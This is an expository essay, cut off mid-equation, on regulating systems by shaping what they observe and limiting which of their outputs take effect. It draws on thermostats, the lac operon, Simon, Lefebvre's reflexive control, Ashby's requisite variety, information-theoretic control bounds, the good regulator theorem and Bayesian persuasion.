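# Regulating Automated and Adaptive Systems Through Their Inputs and Outputs

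## What it means to regulate through information

Regulation through information influences a system by managing what it observes and which of its outputs take effect, without changing the rule that turns observations into outputs. It is used in engineering, law, biology and military planning, usually under other names. When an internet router drops a few packets, the computers sending traffic through it send data more slowly. When a law forbids lenders to consider an applicant's race, a lender's scoring program has to work from the rest of the file. When a biologist adds a compound to a flask of bacteria, the bacteria start to make a protein. These interventions influence a system without rebuilding it or determining exactly what it will do next.

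A *regulator* acts to keep the behaviour of another system, the *subject*, within acceptable bounds. The regulator may be an agency, an engineer, a program or a molecule. The subject's *policy* is its rule for turning what it observes into what it does. Observing doesn't require a mind. A thermostat observes temperature through a metal strip that bends as it warms. The subject also doesn't need to know what the regulator is trying to achieve. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Regulation* reproduces a definition by the cyberneticist Klaus Krippendorff, in which the regulator responds to departures from some expectation, while the regulated part responds only to disturbances and to the regulator's action, without information about the expectation.

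### The loop and the two places to act on it

A subject and its surroundings form a loop. Part of the world's state reaches the subject as an observation, o, and the subject's policy, π, turns it into an action, a = π(o). The action changes the world, and the next observation comes from the changed world. A wall thermostat normally regulates a room, but it is also a convenient example of a subject. If its dial is set to 20 °C, the state is the room's temperature, the observation is the temperature at the sensor, and the policy is to run the boiler below 20 °C and stop it above.

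Now suppose someone puts a lit lamp beside the thermostat. If the lamp keeps the sensor 3 degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the boiler stops when the room reaches 17, so the room settles around there instead of 20. The dial and wiring are unchanged, but the policy receives o + 3 instead of o. *Input-side regulation* means changing, adding or withholding what the subject observes, and it acts before observation.

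If a window blows open, the sensor cools along with the room and the boiler comes on sooner, so the lamp does not determine when the boiler runs. The thermostat keeps compensating for draughts, sunshine and visitors without the lamp's owner needing to know about them.

A regulator can also intervene after the subject acts, by limiting which outputs take effect or what effect they have. This is *output-side regulation*. For example, a timer on the boiler's gas supply might let it burn for at most twenty minutes in any hour. The boiler would then burn for the full ten minutes the thermostat calls for on a mild day, but for only twenty of the forty it calls for on a very cold night. An unregulated subject produces π(o), while one regulated at both ends produces k(π(g(o))). The regulator chooses g, which alters observations, and k, which limits actions, but does not change π.

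Because the system is a loop, the two kinds of regulation affect each other. The timer makes the room colder, which lowers the next reading, so the thermostat calls for heat for longer. The regulator also has to control the route it is using. If a second sensor in the hallway can switch on the same boiler, the lamp has much less influence. An *unmanaged channel* is any route outside the regulator's control by which information reaches the subject or effects leave it.

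The connection between regulation and information goes back at least to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics. In a 1956 passage quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Regulator*, Ashby described a good regulator as a barrier to information. For example, a good air conditioner prevents someone in a room with the blinds drawn from telling whether it is hot outside. Ashby's idea of blocking variety leads to ways of measuring control with entropy, and it also shows that keeping information away from a system can protect it as well as restrict it.

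### Four levers

A regulator that wants to change what a subject does has, broadly, four options. It can alter the subject itself, for example by turning a thermostat down to 17 degrees or replacing it. It can change the payoffs, which works on a tenant who pays the gas bill but not on a thermostat. It can use physical force, such as shutting the gas valve. Or it can manage the subject's information.

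Control theorists have drawn up similar lists. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) surveys sixty years of Western and Russian work on designing rules for participants with their own aims, and classifies control by the part of the organisation it changes. Staff and structure control correspond roughly to rebuilding. Motivational control changes what people want or gain, informational control changes the information they have when they decide, and institutional control changes which actions are open to them. Novikov calls institutional control the harshest of these last three and informational control the softest and least studied.

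Institutional control is a form of output-side regulation in which the regulator picks a set of permitted actions and the subject takes the one it prefers. If the set contains only one action, the subject has no choice, and the effect is the same as force. With a larger set, the subject's policy still partly determines what it does. Output limits therefore lie on a scale with force at one end, and a regulator moves toward that end by tightening the limit.

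Whether constraints or incentives cost less depends on the case. Novikov defines a "price of prohibition" as the minimum cost of ruling out the actions that a subject would prefer to the required one, and compares it with the minimum cost of inducing the subject to choose the required action. Where prohibition never costs more than inducement, constraints do at least as well as incentives. For example, putting concrete blocks across a bus lane probably costs less than paying every driver to stay out of it.

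These methods of regulation overlap. A blocked output physically limits a system but can also convey information, as when a driver who meets the concrete blocks learns that the lane is closed and looks for another route. A fine changes payoffs, but it affects behaviour only if people know about it. Training examples reach a learning system as information, and learning from them changes its policy. Every signal also has a physical carrier, such as the real heat from the lamp that warms the sensor.

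One way to distinguish force from information and payoffs is to imagine the system following a different policy. If the thermostat controlled a cooling unit instead of a boiler, it would switch the machine on above 20 degrees rather than below, and the lamp would make the machine run more rather than less. The direction of the lamp's effect depends on the policy because the lamp acts through it. Cutting off the machine's power stops it under either policy. Payoffs also work through the policy, so this test does not separate them from information. Those two differ in what they change. A higher gas price changes what the tenant gets from each setting of the dial, whereas a false meter reading changes only the tenant's evidence.

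### A gene switch

In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, biologists know the whole mechanism of one example down to the molecules. The bacterium grows best on glucose but can also live on lactose, the sugar in milk, if it makes the necessary proteins. The genes for three of these proteins sit side by side on its chromosome and switch on and off together. One encodes a pump that brings lactose into the cell, and another encodes an enzyme that splits it. Biologists call this block of genes the *lac operon*. François Jacob and Jacques Monod published the classic account of its control in 1961, and Bich, Mossio and colleagues, in *Biological regulation*, use the operon as a test case for a theory of what regulation is.

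To make the proteins, the cell must first copy the genes into RNA, a step called transcription. The copying enzyme, RNA polymerase, starts from a stretch of DNA called the promoter, which is close to another stretch called the operator. When there is no lactose, a protein called the *lac* repressor binds to the operator and blocks transcription. When lactose enters the cell, the cell converts a little of it into a related sugar, allolactose, which acts as the *inducer*. Allolactose binds to the repressor, which then changes shape and releases the DNA.

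That alone does not give full transcription, because the polymerase starts poorly at this promoter without help. A second protein, CAP, helps it, but CAP binds to the DNA only when it carries a small molecule called cyclic AMP. In the classic model, cyclic AMP levels are high when glucose is scarce and fall when it is present. So the cell makes lactose enzymes in quantity when it has lactose but lacks glucose. Bich and colleagues point out that this arrangement keeps the cell from wastefully running two sugar pathways at once and from running neither, which would be fatal.

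Isopropyl β-D-1-thiogalactopyranoside (IPTG) resembles allolactose closely enough to bind the repressor and pull it off the operator. But IPTG has a sulphur atom in place of the oxygen in the bond that the lactose-splitting enzyme would cut, so the enzyme cannot cut it and the cell gets no food from it. Cells living on something else, such as glycerol, make lactose-digesting enzymes when IPTG is added, even when no lactose is present.

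| Glucose | Lactose | IPTG | Repressor on the operator | Help from CAP | *lac* genes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | no | yes | little | off |
| yes | yes | no | mostly not | little | low |
| no | no | no | yes | yes | off |
| no | yes | no | no | yes | on |
| no | no | yes | no | yes | on, to no purpose |
| yes | no | yes | no | little | reduced |

IPTG acts like the lamp on the shelf. Normally, the bacterium's repressor is occupied when food is available, but IPTG occupies it without providing food. Molecular biologists routinely use IPTG to make cells produce a chosen protein, whose gene they have spliced in behind the same switch. IPTG suits this purpose because cells can't use it as food, so a dose stays roughly constant throughout an experiment, whereas a lactose signal fades as the cells eat the lactose.

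The experimenter sets the concentration of IPTG in the flask and, at a high enough dose, the state of the repressor, but the cell's own chemistry determines the rest. If glucose is present, the same dose produces less expression. Even with the switch fully on, the yield depends on how fast the cell is growing and what raw materials it has to spare. At intermediate doses, genetically identical cells in one flask can split into a group that is on and a group that is off, because a cell that happens to start with more pumps takes in more inducer and so makes more pumps, while a cell that starts with fewer stays off.

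Experiments with mutant strains provide a real version of the policy-swapping test from the previous section. In some strains, the repressor cannot bind the inducer IPTG, so the *lac* genes stay off even when it is present. Strains with no working repressor have the genes on with or without IPTG. IPTG therefore affects the genes only through the cell's own rule for responding to it.

### Regulation and mere feedback

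Biologists often use "regulation" for anything that keeps a living system steady, but Bich and colleagues define the term more narrowly. In their account, an organism has a core network, C, which makes and maintains the organism's parts, and it may also have a dedicated subsystem, R, which does not make or maintain them. Regulation occurs when R meets five conditions. The organism itself produces R. The activity of R is "dynamically decoupled" from C, meaning that it does not rise and fall with the rate at which C produces R's components. A specific change inside or outside the organism activates R. R then shifts C from one working regime to another, and the new regime can cope with the change that activated R.

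Bich and colleagues contrast this with feedback inhibition. In many metabolic pathways, the end product binds to an enzyme near the start of the pathway and slows it, so that the product does not pile up. Textbooks commonly call this regulation, but Bich and colleagues call it dynamic stability, because the slowed enzyme is one of the pathway's working parts and the slowing follows directly from the amounts of the substances involved. The *lac* repressor, by contrast, is separate from the process it switches. It digests nothing, and its effect depends on its shape and what is bound to it rather than on how much of it there is. Bich and colleagues cite a count of about four copies per cell.

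This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the *lac* switch itself responds to the concentrations of two products of metabolism, allolactose and cyclic AMP. Even so, one component does the work, and a separate component only selects which work gets done.

By their definition, the experimenter with the IPTG is not regulating the cell, because the cell did not make the experimenter and the resulting regime does not help the cell cope. That restriction suits a theory of organisms, but it would rule out every government agency, so the wider sense of "regulator" has to drop it. Decoupling, the feature that lets a cell switch regimes quickly, still explains why an outsider can switch them too. The repressor responds to a molecule's shape and not directly to the food that usually comes with it, so a chemist can use any other molecule of the right shape.

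### Underdetermination

In the lamp and IPTG examples, the regulator narrows what the subject does but leaves some of it open. Let u be the regulator's signal or limit, and let X be all the local conditions the subject might meet that the regulator does not control, such as draughts, glucose levels, or the number of pumps a cell starts with. Let A(u) be the set of everything the subject might do under u as conditions range over X. Behaviour is *underdetermined* by u if A(u) has more than one member. In that case the regulator fixes the set, and the subject's policy determines which member occurs under the conditions it meets. The subject's *residual freedom* is the variation within A(u).

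None of this requires chance. The thermostat is deterministic, and the only reason the lamp's position does not fully determine when the boiler runs is that the running times also depend on the weather.

Regulation succeeds when A(u) lies inside B, the set of behaviours that the regulator finds acceptable. This is separate from how much freedom the regulation leaves. A regulator can fail even after restricting a subject to one action, if that action is unacceptable, and can succeed while leaving many actions open, if all of them are acceptable.

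Leaving a choice open is useful when the subject knows something the regulator does not. Suppose the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the loss from a mistake is the square of the distance from the right number. Only the subject can see that number. If the regulator dictates an action, the best it can do is ½, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the subject choose, and the subject's own aims lead it to pick a number 0.2 too high every time, the average loss is 0.2², or 0.04. Letting the subject choose remains better until its bias reaches about 0.29. With a bias of 0.2, forbidding any action above 0.8 reduces the average loss further, to about 0.029, because it limits the subject's excess at the top of the range and still lets the subject use its knowledge below that. Economists study such problems as delegation, in a line of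 work that Novikov traces to Bengt Holmström.

The regulator in this example only needs to know roughly how far the subject's aims differ from its own. It never learns what the right number was. The argument depends on the regulator having this rough estimate, which is much easier to get than the right number, though not trivial. If their aims differ greatly, or the subject has no special knowledge, the regulator has no reason to give the subject discretion. The same is true when a single bad action would be ruinous, because the average outcome is then the wrong measure.

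Novikov gives two ways to score a control that leaves several actions possible. One uses the action that is best for the regulator, which assumes that a subject with no preference among the actions will choose that one. The Russian literature calls this assumption the benevolence hypothesis. The other uses the action that is worst for the regulator, so the regulator is guaranteed at least that result. A regulator with no reason to expect benevolence should use the worst case. The set of possible actions, A(u), holds for a given policy, but a subject that learns or evolves may change its policy in response to u.

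### Simon's premises and Lefebvre's grounds

Two writers described regulation through information in general terms between the 1940s and the 1960s, and they wanted nearly opposite things from it.

In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, the political scientist Herbert Simon treats a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, some about facts and some about what is worth pursuing. An organisation influences its employees' decisions by supplying premises. If it supplied all of them, the employee would have nothing to decide. In practice it supplies only some, and the employee has discretion over the rest. Head office may give a purchasing clerk a budget, a delivery date and a list of approved suppliers, but the clerk still chooses the supplier, using things head office doesn't know, such as which firm answered the phone last time.

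Simon describes supervisors as "influencing" rather than "directing" the staff who do the work, because giving orders is only one of several ways to affect what those staff decide. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) lists these ways: dividing up the work, setting standard practices, passing decisions down through authority and influence, opening channels of communication in all directions, and training and indoctrination. Communication manages the information a person has for today's decisions, whereas indoctrination, if it works, permanently changes the person's policy. In a 1988 interview, Simon counted the treatment of decisions as the processing of premises among his book's main novelties, along with bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation. The two ideas are connected, because someone who could check every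 premise would be much harder to steer by supplying premises.

In the early 1960s Vladimir Lefebvre worked at a computing centre of the Soviet Ministry of Defence, in a group assigned to automate military decisions. Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, recounts that in 1963 Lefebvre proposed a system of three units: one to simulate one's own decisions, one to simulate the adversary's, and one to decide. The notion of *reflexive control* came from this proposal. Lefebvre and G. L. Smolyan's *Algebra of Conflict* (1968), in the translation Chotikul quotes, defines it as "transferring grounds for making decisions from one opponent to the other". Thomas (2004) translates the key phrase as the "reasons or bases" for decisions, which is close to Simon's premises.

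In reflexive control, the opponent reasons for itself, but from material the controlling side has prepared. That material can be a false picture of the battlefield, a goal, or a doctrine, meaning a general method for solving the kind of problem at hand. Lefebvre also counts disguises and provocations as reflexive control. His theory is more ambitious than Simon's because the controlling side aims to settle in advance which decision the opponent will reach by its own logic, so that A(u) has only one member.

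Simon's head office can leave the clerk's reasoning alone because it does not much mind which approved supplier gets the order. Lefebvre's controller wants a particular decision, and so has to model the opponent's reasoning accurately enough to predict its conclusion, including whatever the opponent believes about the controller. If the model is wrong, the planted information may produce a quite different decision. In Chotikul's account, the Soviet theorists thought that reflexive control could even do without feedback when checking its effects would be too difficult or expensive. The controller would then not discover a mistake until the opponent acted.

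How well it worked is uncertain. Chotikul's study, prepared for an American military task force, drew on published literature and interviews with two Soviet émigrés. Chotikul says that its main historical hypotheses remain unproved, and mentions successful experiments without describing them. Novikov, writing in the Russian control-theory tradition, notes that Lefebvre's own models were qualitative, with no payoffs or notion of equilibrium.

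Novikov and A. G. Chkhartishvili supplied these from 2003 onwards. In their version, each participant has beliefs about the situation, about the others' beliefs, and so on, and acts as well as it can given those beliefs. The controller chooses which beliefs to bring about. Novikov and Chkhartishvili call the resulting pattern of behaviour stable if everyone observes the results they expected. They point out that it can be stable even when the beliefs behind it are false, as long as nothing the participants see contradicts them. When an observation does contradict them, the participants have a reason to revise their beliefs, and the controller can no longer count on the same behaviour.

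## How far a signal or a limit can narrow behaviour

The set A(u) lists what a subject may still do under a given signal or limit, but it does not show how likely each action is. A boiler that runs for one minute in ten has the same two possible actions, on and off, as one that runs half the time, but it is much easier to guess whether the first boiler is on at a given moment. *Entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, accounts for these probabilities.

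When all the actions are equally likely, entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which one occurred. Eight equally likely actions need three questions, because each answer halves the list, so their entropy is 3 bits. In general, if the subject takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy of its action is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A boiler that runs half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that runs a tenth of the time has 0.47 bits. A subject that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero.

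### Measuring residual freedom

Let U be the regulator's signal. The *conditional entropy* H(A|U) is the average uncertainty about the action for someone who already knows the signal, and it measures the subject's residual freedom. The *mutual information* I(U;A) is the amount by which knowing the signal reduces the uncertainty, so

H(A|U) = H(A) − I(U;A).

Suppose a delivery driver uses eight routes equally often, four north of a river and four south of it. A dispatcher then starts sending the message "north" or "south" each morning, each on half the days, and the driver always complies. The message carries 1 bit of information about the route, so the driver's freedom falls from 3 bits to 2, equivalent to a free choice among four routes. If the driver misreads the message one day in ten, it carries 0.53 bits and leaves 2.47 bits of freedom.

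Now suppose the dispatcher sends no messages, but the city permanently closes six of the eight routes and the driver uses the other two equally often. H(A) falls from 3 bits to 1. Since no signal varies, I(U;A) is zero, and the residual freedom is the whole 1 bit. The closure narrows the driver's behaviour more than the messages did, but its effect appears in H(A), while theirs appears in I(U;A).

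Limits and signals therefore narrow behaviour differently. With the messages, the driver still uses all eight routes over a month, and the dispatcher can keep the driver north of the river on days when the south floods. The closure rules out the same six routes every day, including days when one of them would be best, but it works even if the driver never reads a message. A regulator can also combine the two. If the city closes two routes on each side and the dispatcher picks the side, H(A) is 2 bits, and the message accounts for 1 bit, leaving 1.

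Mutual information can overstate a regulator's influence. If the dispatcher writes "north" only on mornings when the radio has already reported flooding in the south, the message and the route will match perfectly even if the driver never opens the message. To find out how much the messages affect the route, the dispatcher would have to send some at random. Entropy gives rare events very little weight. An action that the subject takes once in a million times adds about 0.00002 bits, even if it is catastrophic, so a regulator still has to check that every member of A(u) is acceptable.

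### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby treated regulation as a game on a table. A disturbance picks the row, the regulator sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that if the regulator always made the same move, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of its own moves. In bits,

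H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(regulator).

No outcome occurs more than once in a column, so the column (the regulator's move) and the outcome together identify the row (the disturbance). The move and the outcome must therefore jointly contain at least as much information as the disturbance, so H(disturbance) can't exceed H(regulator) + H(outcome).

For example, an unheated room stays at 20 °C in mild weather and is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 degrees colder in five other kinds of weather. All six kinds are equally likely. The room's heater has three settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The table gives the room's temperature at each setting, with the best result for each kind of weather in bold.

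| Weather lowers the room by | Heater off | Low (+4) | High (+8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | **20** | 24 | 28 |
| 2 | **18** | 22 | 26 |
| 4 | 16 | **20** | 24 |
| 6 | 14 | **18** | 22 |
| 8 | 12 | 16 | **20** |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | **18** |

The weather has an entropy of 2.58 bits and the heater's setting 1.58, so the room temperature must have at least 1 bit. It has exactly 1 bit, because the room is at 18 degrees on half the days and 20 on the other half. No other rule for choosing among these three settings could do better. A heater with six settings, 2 degrees apart, could hold the room at 20 in all weathers. Having enough settings is necessary but not sufficient, since extra settings that added 30, 40 and 50 degrees would not help. Fewer settings can be enough when the target range is wider. If any temperature from 16 to 20 degrees is acceptable, the heater needs only two settings,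 off and adding 6 degrees.

The law depends on the assumption about columns. With thick enough insulation, the room might stay at 20 in all six kinds of weather with the heater off. The "off" column would then contain the same outcome six times, and the heater would need no variety. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to AI agents built on language models but omits this condition, stating that complete control of an environment requires a regulator with at least as much variety as the environment. The regulator has to match only the variety that would otherwise reach the outcome.

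Wang and colleagues also point out that an agent needs both a large stock of actions and the ability to tell apart the situations that call for different ones. They therefore limit what an agent can handle to the variety of its outputs or the variety of its internal states, whichever is smaller. Ashby's game leaves out the problem of telling situations apart, because the regulator sees every disturbance before it moves.

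### What observation is worth

A regulator can affect a system without observing it, which engineers call *open-loop* control. A hand brake, for example, acts the same way whatever the car is doing. In *closed-loop* control, the regulator observes the system and acts on what it finds. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much observation can add to the regulator's effect.

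Let S be the state of the system before the regulator acts and S′ its state afterwards, and let U now be any action of the regulator. Let F be the fall in entropy, H(S) − H(S′), and let F₀ be the largest fall that any single fixed action could produce from any starting distribution of states. Then

F ≤ F₀ + I(S;U).

Each bit of information about the state buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond F₀.

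Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a short proof. When the regulator observes the system and takes a particular action u, it has the same effect as a blind regulator that always chooses u, acting on a system that starts in the narrower range of states found on those occasions. The entropy can therefore fall by at most F₀, so H(S′|u) ≥ H(S|u) − F₀. Averaging over all the actions gives H(S′|U) ≥ H(S|U) − F₀. Someone who doesn't know which action the regulator took is at least as uncertain as someone who does, so H(S′) ≥ H(S′|U). Subtracting from H(S) then gives F ≤ F₀ + H(S) − H(S|U), and the last two terms are I(S;U).

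The simplest example is a switch that is at 0 or 1 with equal probability, which the regulator can either leave alone or flip. Without a sensor, the regulator can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown switch leaves it unknown, so F₀ is zero. With a perfect sensor, it flips the switch whenever it is at 1, and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to zero. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the switch ends up in the wrong position one time in ten and keeps 0.47 bits of entropy. The uncertainty has fallen by 0.53 bits, which equals the information the sensor provided.

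One bit of observation can reduce the final uncertainty by more than one bit compared with acting blindly in the same situation. Imagine a machine with 32 states and a button for each. The matching button sends the machine to its rest state, and any other button sends it at random to one of the other 31. Suppose the machine is equally likely to be in either of two states, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. A regulator that can see which state it is in presses the right button and leaves no uncertainty. A blind regulator has to guess, is wrong half the time, and leaves almost 3.5 bits. The bound still holds because F₀ covers all starting distributions, including those where the machine starts in one known state. A blind regulator could then press the right button too, so F₀ is zero and not negative.

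A regulator can also fail to use all the information in its observations. Suppose a room's temperature varies around its target in a bell curve, and the thermometer's errors follow a bell curve of the same width. Each reading then contains half a bit of information about the room's temperature. If the regulator corrects by the full reading, it replaces the room's error with the thermometer's, so the temperature varies as much as before. Correcting by half the reading halves the variance, which uses the full half bit. Touchette and Lloyd show that, in general, the right fraction is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the room's temperature and N is the variance of the thermometer's errors.

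A regulator must constantly observe some systems just to stop uncertainty about their state from growing. In the chaotic systems that Touchette and Lloyd consider, every available action spreads neighbouring states further apart, so F₀ is negative. If the gaps at least double with each step, the regulator must obtain at least one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

The bound applies to a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the version summed over many steps as very weak. That version guarantees only that some strategy satisfies the summed bound, because the sum leaves out connections between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd handle repeated control by counting only the information that is new, given everything the controller has done so far.

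An agency that receives one pass-or-fail report a year on each factory learns at most 1 bit from each report. By tailoring its response to the report, it can therefore remove at most 1 bit of entropy beyond F₀. If a factory has a thousand equally likely ways of running, its entropy is about 10 bits, and tailoring can remove at most about a tenth of that.

However, F₀ can be large. A master switch turns a machine off whatever state it is in, without anyone observing it, and so removes all uncertainty about its state. Many limits are effective because they similarly merge many possibilities into a few. F₀ also includes whatever the subject does to steady itself, as the thermostat does beside the lamp. A regulator that observes little can therefore still do well if it has a blunt limit with acceptable side effects, or a subject that monitors itself.

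### The good regulator theorem

Ashby later went beyond requiring mutual information with the system, in work with the engineer Roger Conant. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), they argue that anyone who wants the best and simplest regulator must model the system. They add that the brain, so far as it regulates well, must learn by forming models of its environment.

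Some regulators respond to the cause of a disturbance before it produces an error. An ordinary thermostat responds only after an error, because the room has to cool before the boiler comes on, so some variation always remains. A cow's brain has a centre that also responds to error, raising heat production when the blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the animal, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because its nerves have already sensed the cold at the skin. Only regulation that responds to the cause can, in principle, hold an outcome perfectly constant.

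Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. The heater in the table does this. If it instead chose between "off" and "low" with equal probability whenever the weather lowered the room by 4 degrees, the room would sometimes be at 16 instead of 20, and the entropy would rise from 1 bit to about 1.3. Always choosing the setting that leads to the more common outcome makes the probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy. So an optimal regulator never randomises between responses that lead to different outcomes. It could still randomise between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator doesn't. It therefore always responds to the same state of the system in the same way, and this function from states to responses is all that they mean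 by a model.

The Good Regulator Theorem uses "model" in a weaker sense than most people would expect. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading in any mathematics paper he has seen. He points out that a regulator that copied the system's state to its output would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) adds that the function from the system's state to the regulator's output may be constant. Someone who always presses a machine's master switch is a perfect regulator by this standard, and so "models" the machine even if they know nothing about it.

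An outcome can also have low entropy and still be bad. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F, or about 177 °C. The thermostat does well by Conant and Ashby's standard because it keeps the temperature consistent, even though the room is far too hot to live in. Touchette and Lloyd are more careful and describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control, not the whole of it.

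Even with this weak notion of a model, "every" in the title is too strong. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex.

### Repairs to the theorem

Wentworth offers two repairs. In the milder one, the regulator receives only some data about the system and chooses the action with the best expected result. If two sets of data give the same probabilities for the system's possible states, the same action is best in both cases. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves *as if* it worked out those probabilities and then threw the data away. It need not actually do so, since a table of answers prepared in advance would behave identically. As *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) points out, neither this version nor the original theorem reveals anything about a regulator's internal structure.

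The more demanding repair adds a memory, which works like the notes of an inspector who tours a factory in the morning and learns only in the afternoon which question to answer. If the question is always whether the boiler is safe, one word is enough. If it could be about anything in the factory, the notes have to preserve everything the tour revealed about the factory, and they will contain nothing else if paper is expensive.

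Wentworth proves a general version of this under four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions, receive its information in at least two stages, and store as little as it can while remaining optimal. The later information must also determine which problem the regulator faces, and the possible problems must be varied enough that any two different conclusions about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. The regulator's memory must then encode exactly the probabilities that the earlier data support. This is a model in the ordinary sense, but the conditions are strict, since few real regulators are optimal and many face the same problem every day.

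Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, do not require the regulator to be optimal, and they redefine what it means to have a model. They treat the regulator and its environment as two connected machines that move in steps without randomness. The regulator is good if there is some set of joint states, all acceptable, that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can then list the environment states paired with it in this set and treat the list as what the regulator "believes". Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that the old list and the reading leave possible.

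This applies to every good regulator in Virgo and colleagues' sense, but only because it requires so little. A doorstop that holds a door open qualifies. It has one internal state, so its "belief" is always that things are fine and will stay fine. A permanently closed road is closer to this case than to that of a detective who rules out suspects one by one, whose beliefs change with the evidence and whose model is therefore richer. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer chooses what counts as acceptable and which interpretation to use, and they do not conclude that designers must begin by building a model.

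*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces entropy with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A short program can produce a steady temperature record, such as 20 repeated a thousand times, but an erratic record needs a long one. Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as programs. Δ is the difference in complexity between the record they produce when they interact and the record the world produces when the regulator's output is zero. The regulator "contains a model" to the extent that knowing its program shortens the description of the world's program, and M is the number of bits saved.

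Given the regulated record, the main result limits the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator to at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). If the regulator makes the record 100 bits simpler (Δ = 100) but shares only 90 bits with the world (M = 90), the bound is about a thousand times lower than if it had shared all 100. The proof assumes a closed, deterministic pair of programs, a fixed length of time, and prior probabilities that halve with each extra bit of program. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so anyone applying the result must estimate it using data compression.

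Ruffini concludes that regulators that share little with their worlds become exponentially unlikely as Δ grows. This goes further than the bound, which covers only one pair of regulator and world at a time. For example, a master switch makes the record of a complicated machine very simple while sharing almost nothing with the machine. Each such pair has a tiny probability, but the number of complicated machines also grows exponentially, so their combined probability can be large.

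An older theorem from control engineering, the *internal model principle*, uses a more precise idea of a model. As Ruffini summarises it, a controller that perfectly and robustly cancels a given class of disturbances in a linear system must contain a copy of the mechanism that generates them. To cancel a steady hum, for example, the controller must be able to produce an oscillation at the same frequency. Without extra assumptions, engineers have no equally general version for nonlinear systems, which include most of what a public agency or a software company would want to regulate.

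### The contrary driver

All these results take the subject's way of responding as given and count the remaining possibilities. Suppose the delivery driver comes to distrust the dispatcher and always goes to the opposite side of the river from the one in the message. The message still carries 1 bit about the route, and the driver still has 2 bits of freedom, just as when the driver complied. A dispatcher who knows about the habit can reverse the messages, but one who doesn't will send "north" when the south floods, and the driver will go south into the flood. Entropy calculations can't predict whether the driver will comply or do the opposite, because that depends on what the driver wants and what the driver thinks the messages are for.

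## Choosing what a reasoning subject is told

A dispatcher who knew what the driver wanted, and how the driver read the messages, could work out in advance which messages the driver would follow. Economists study this problem as *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender (the regulator) chooses what a receiver (the subject) will learn about some fact that matters to both. The receiver updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then does whatever suits it best. The sender can't change the receiver's options or payoffs, and the receiver knows the rule that produces the messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can still strongly influence a perfectly rational receiver. This sender doesn't need to deceive anyone, unlike Lefebvre's controller, who may plant a false picture of the battlefield.

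### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge has to convict or acquit a defendant. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. A judge who learns nothing more acquits everyone, since that is right 70% of the time.

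The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the result in full. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate one. Suppose the investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. For 100 defendants, the reports come out as follows:

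| | Reported guilty | Reported innocent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Chance of guilt after the report | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdict | convict | acquit |

After a report of guilt, the judge thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, so convicting is as good as acquitting. By assumption, an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, so the judge convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

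The judge has reasoned correctly but gained nothing. The 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions are correct, for a total of 70 correct verdicts. The judge would also have reached 70 by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone. A perfect investigation would have made all 100 verdicts correct.

### The two constraints on the sender

Let p(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, here guilt or innocence, and let q(m|ω) be the probability that the sender's rule produces message m in that state. If P(m) is the overall probability of the message and P(ω|m) is the receiver's belief after it, then

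Σ P(m) P(ω|m) = p(ω),

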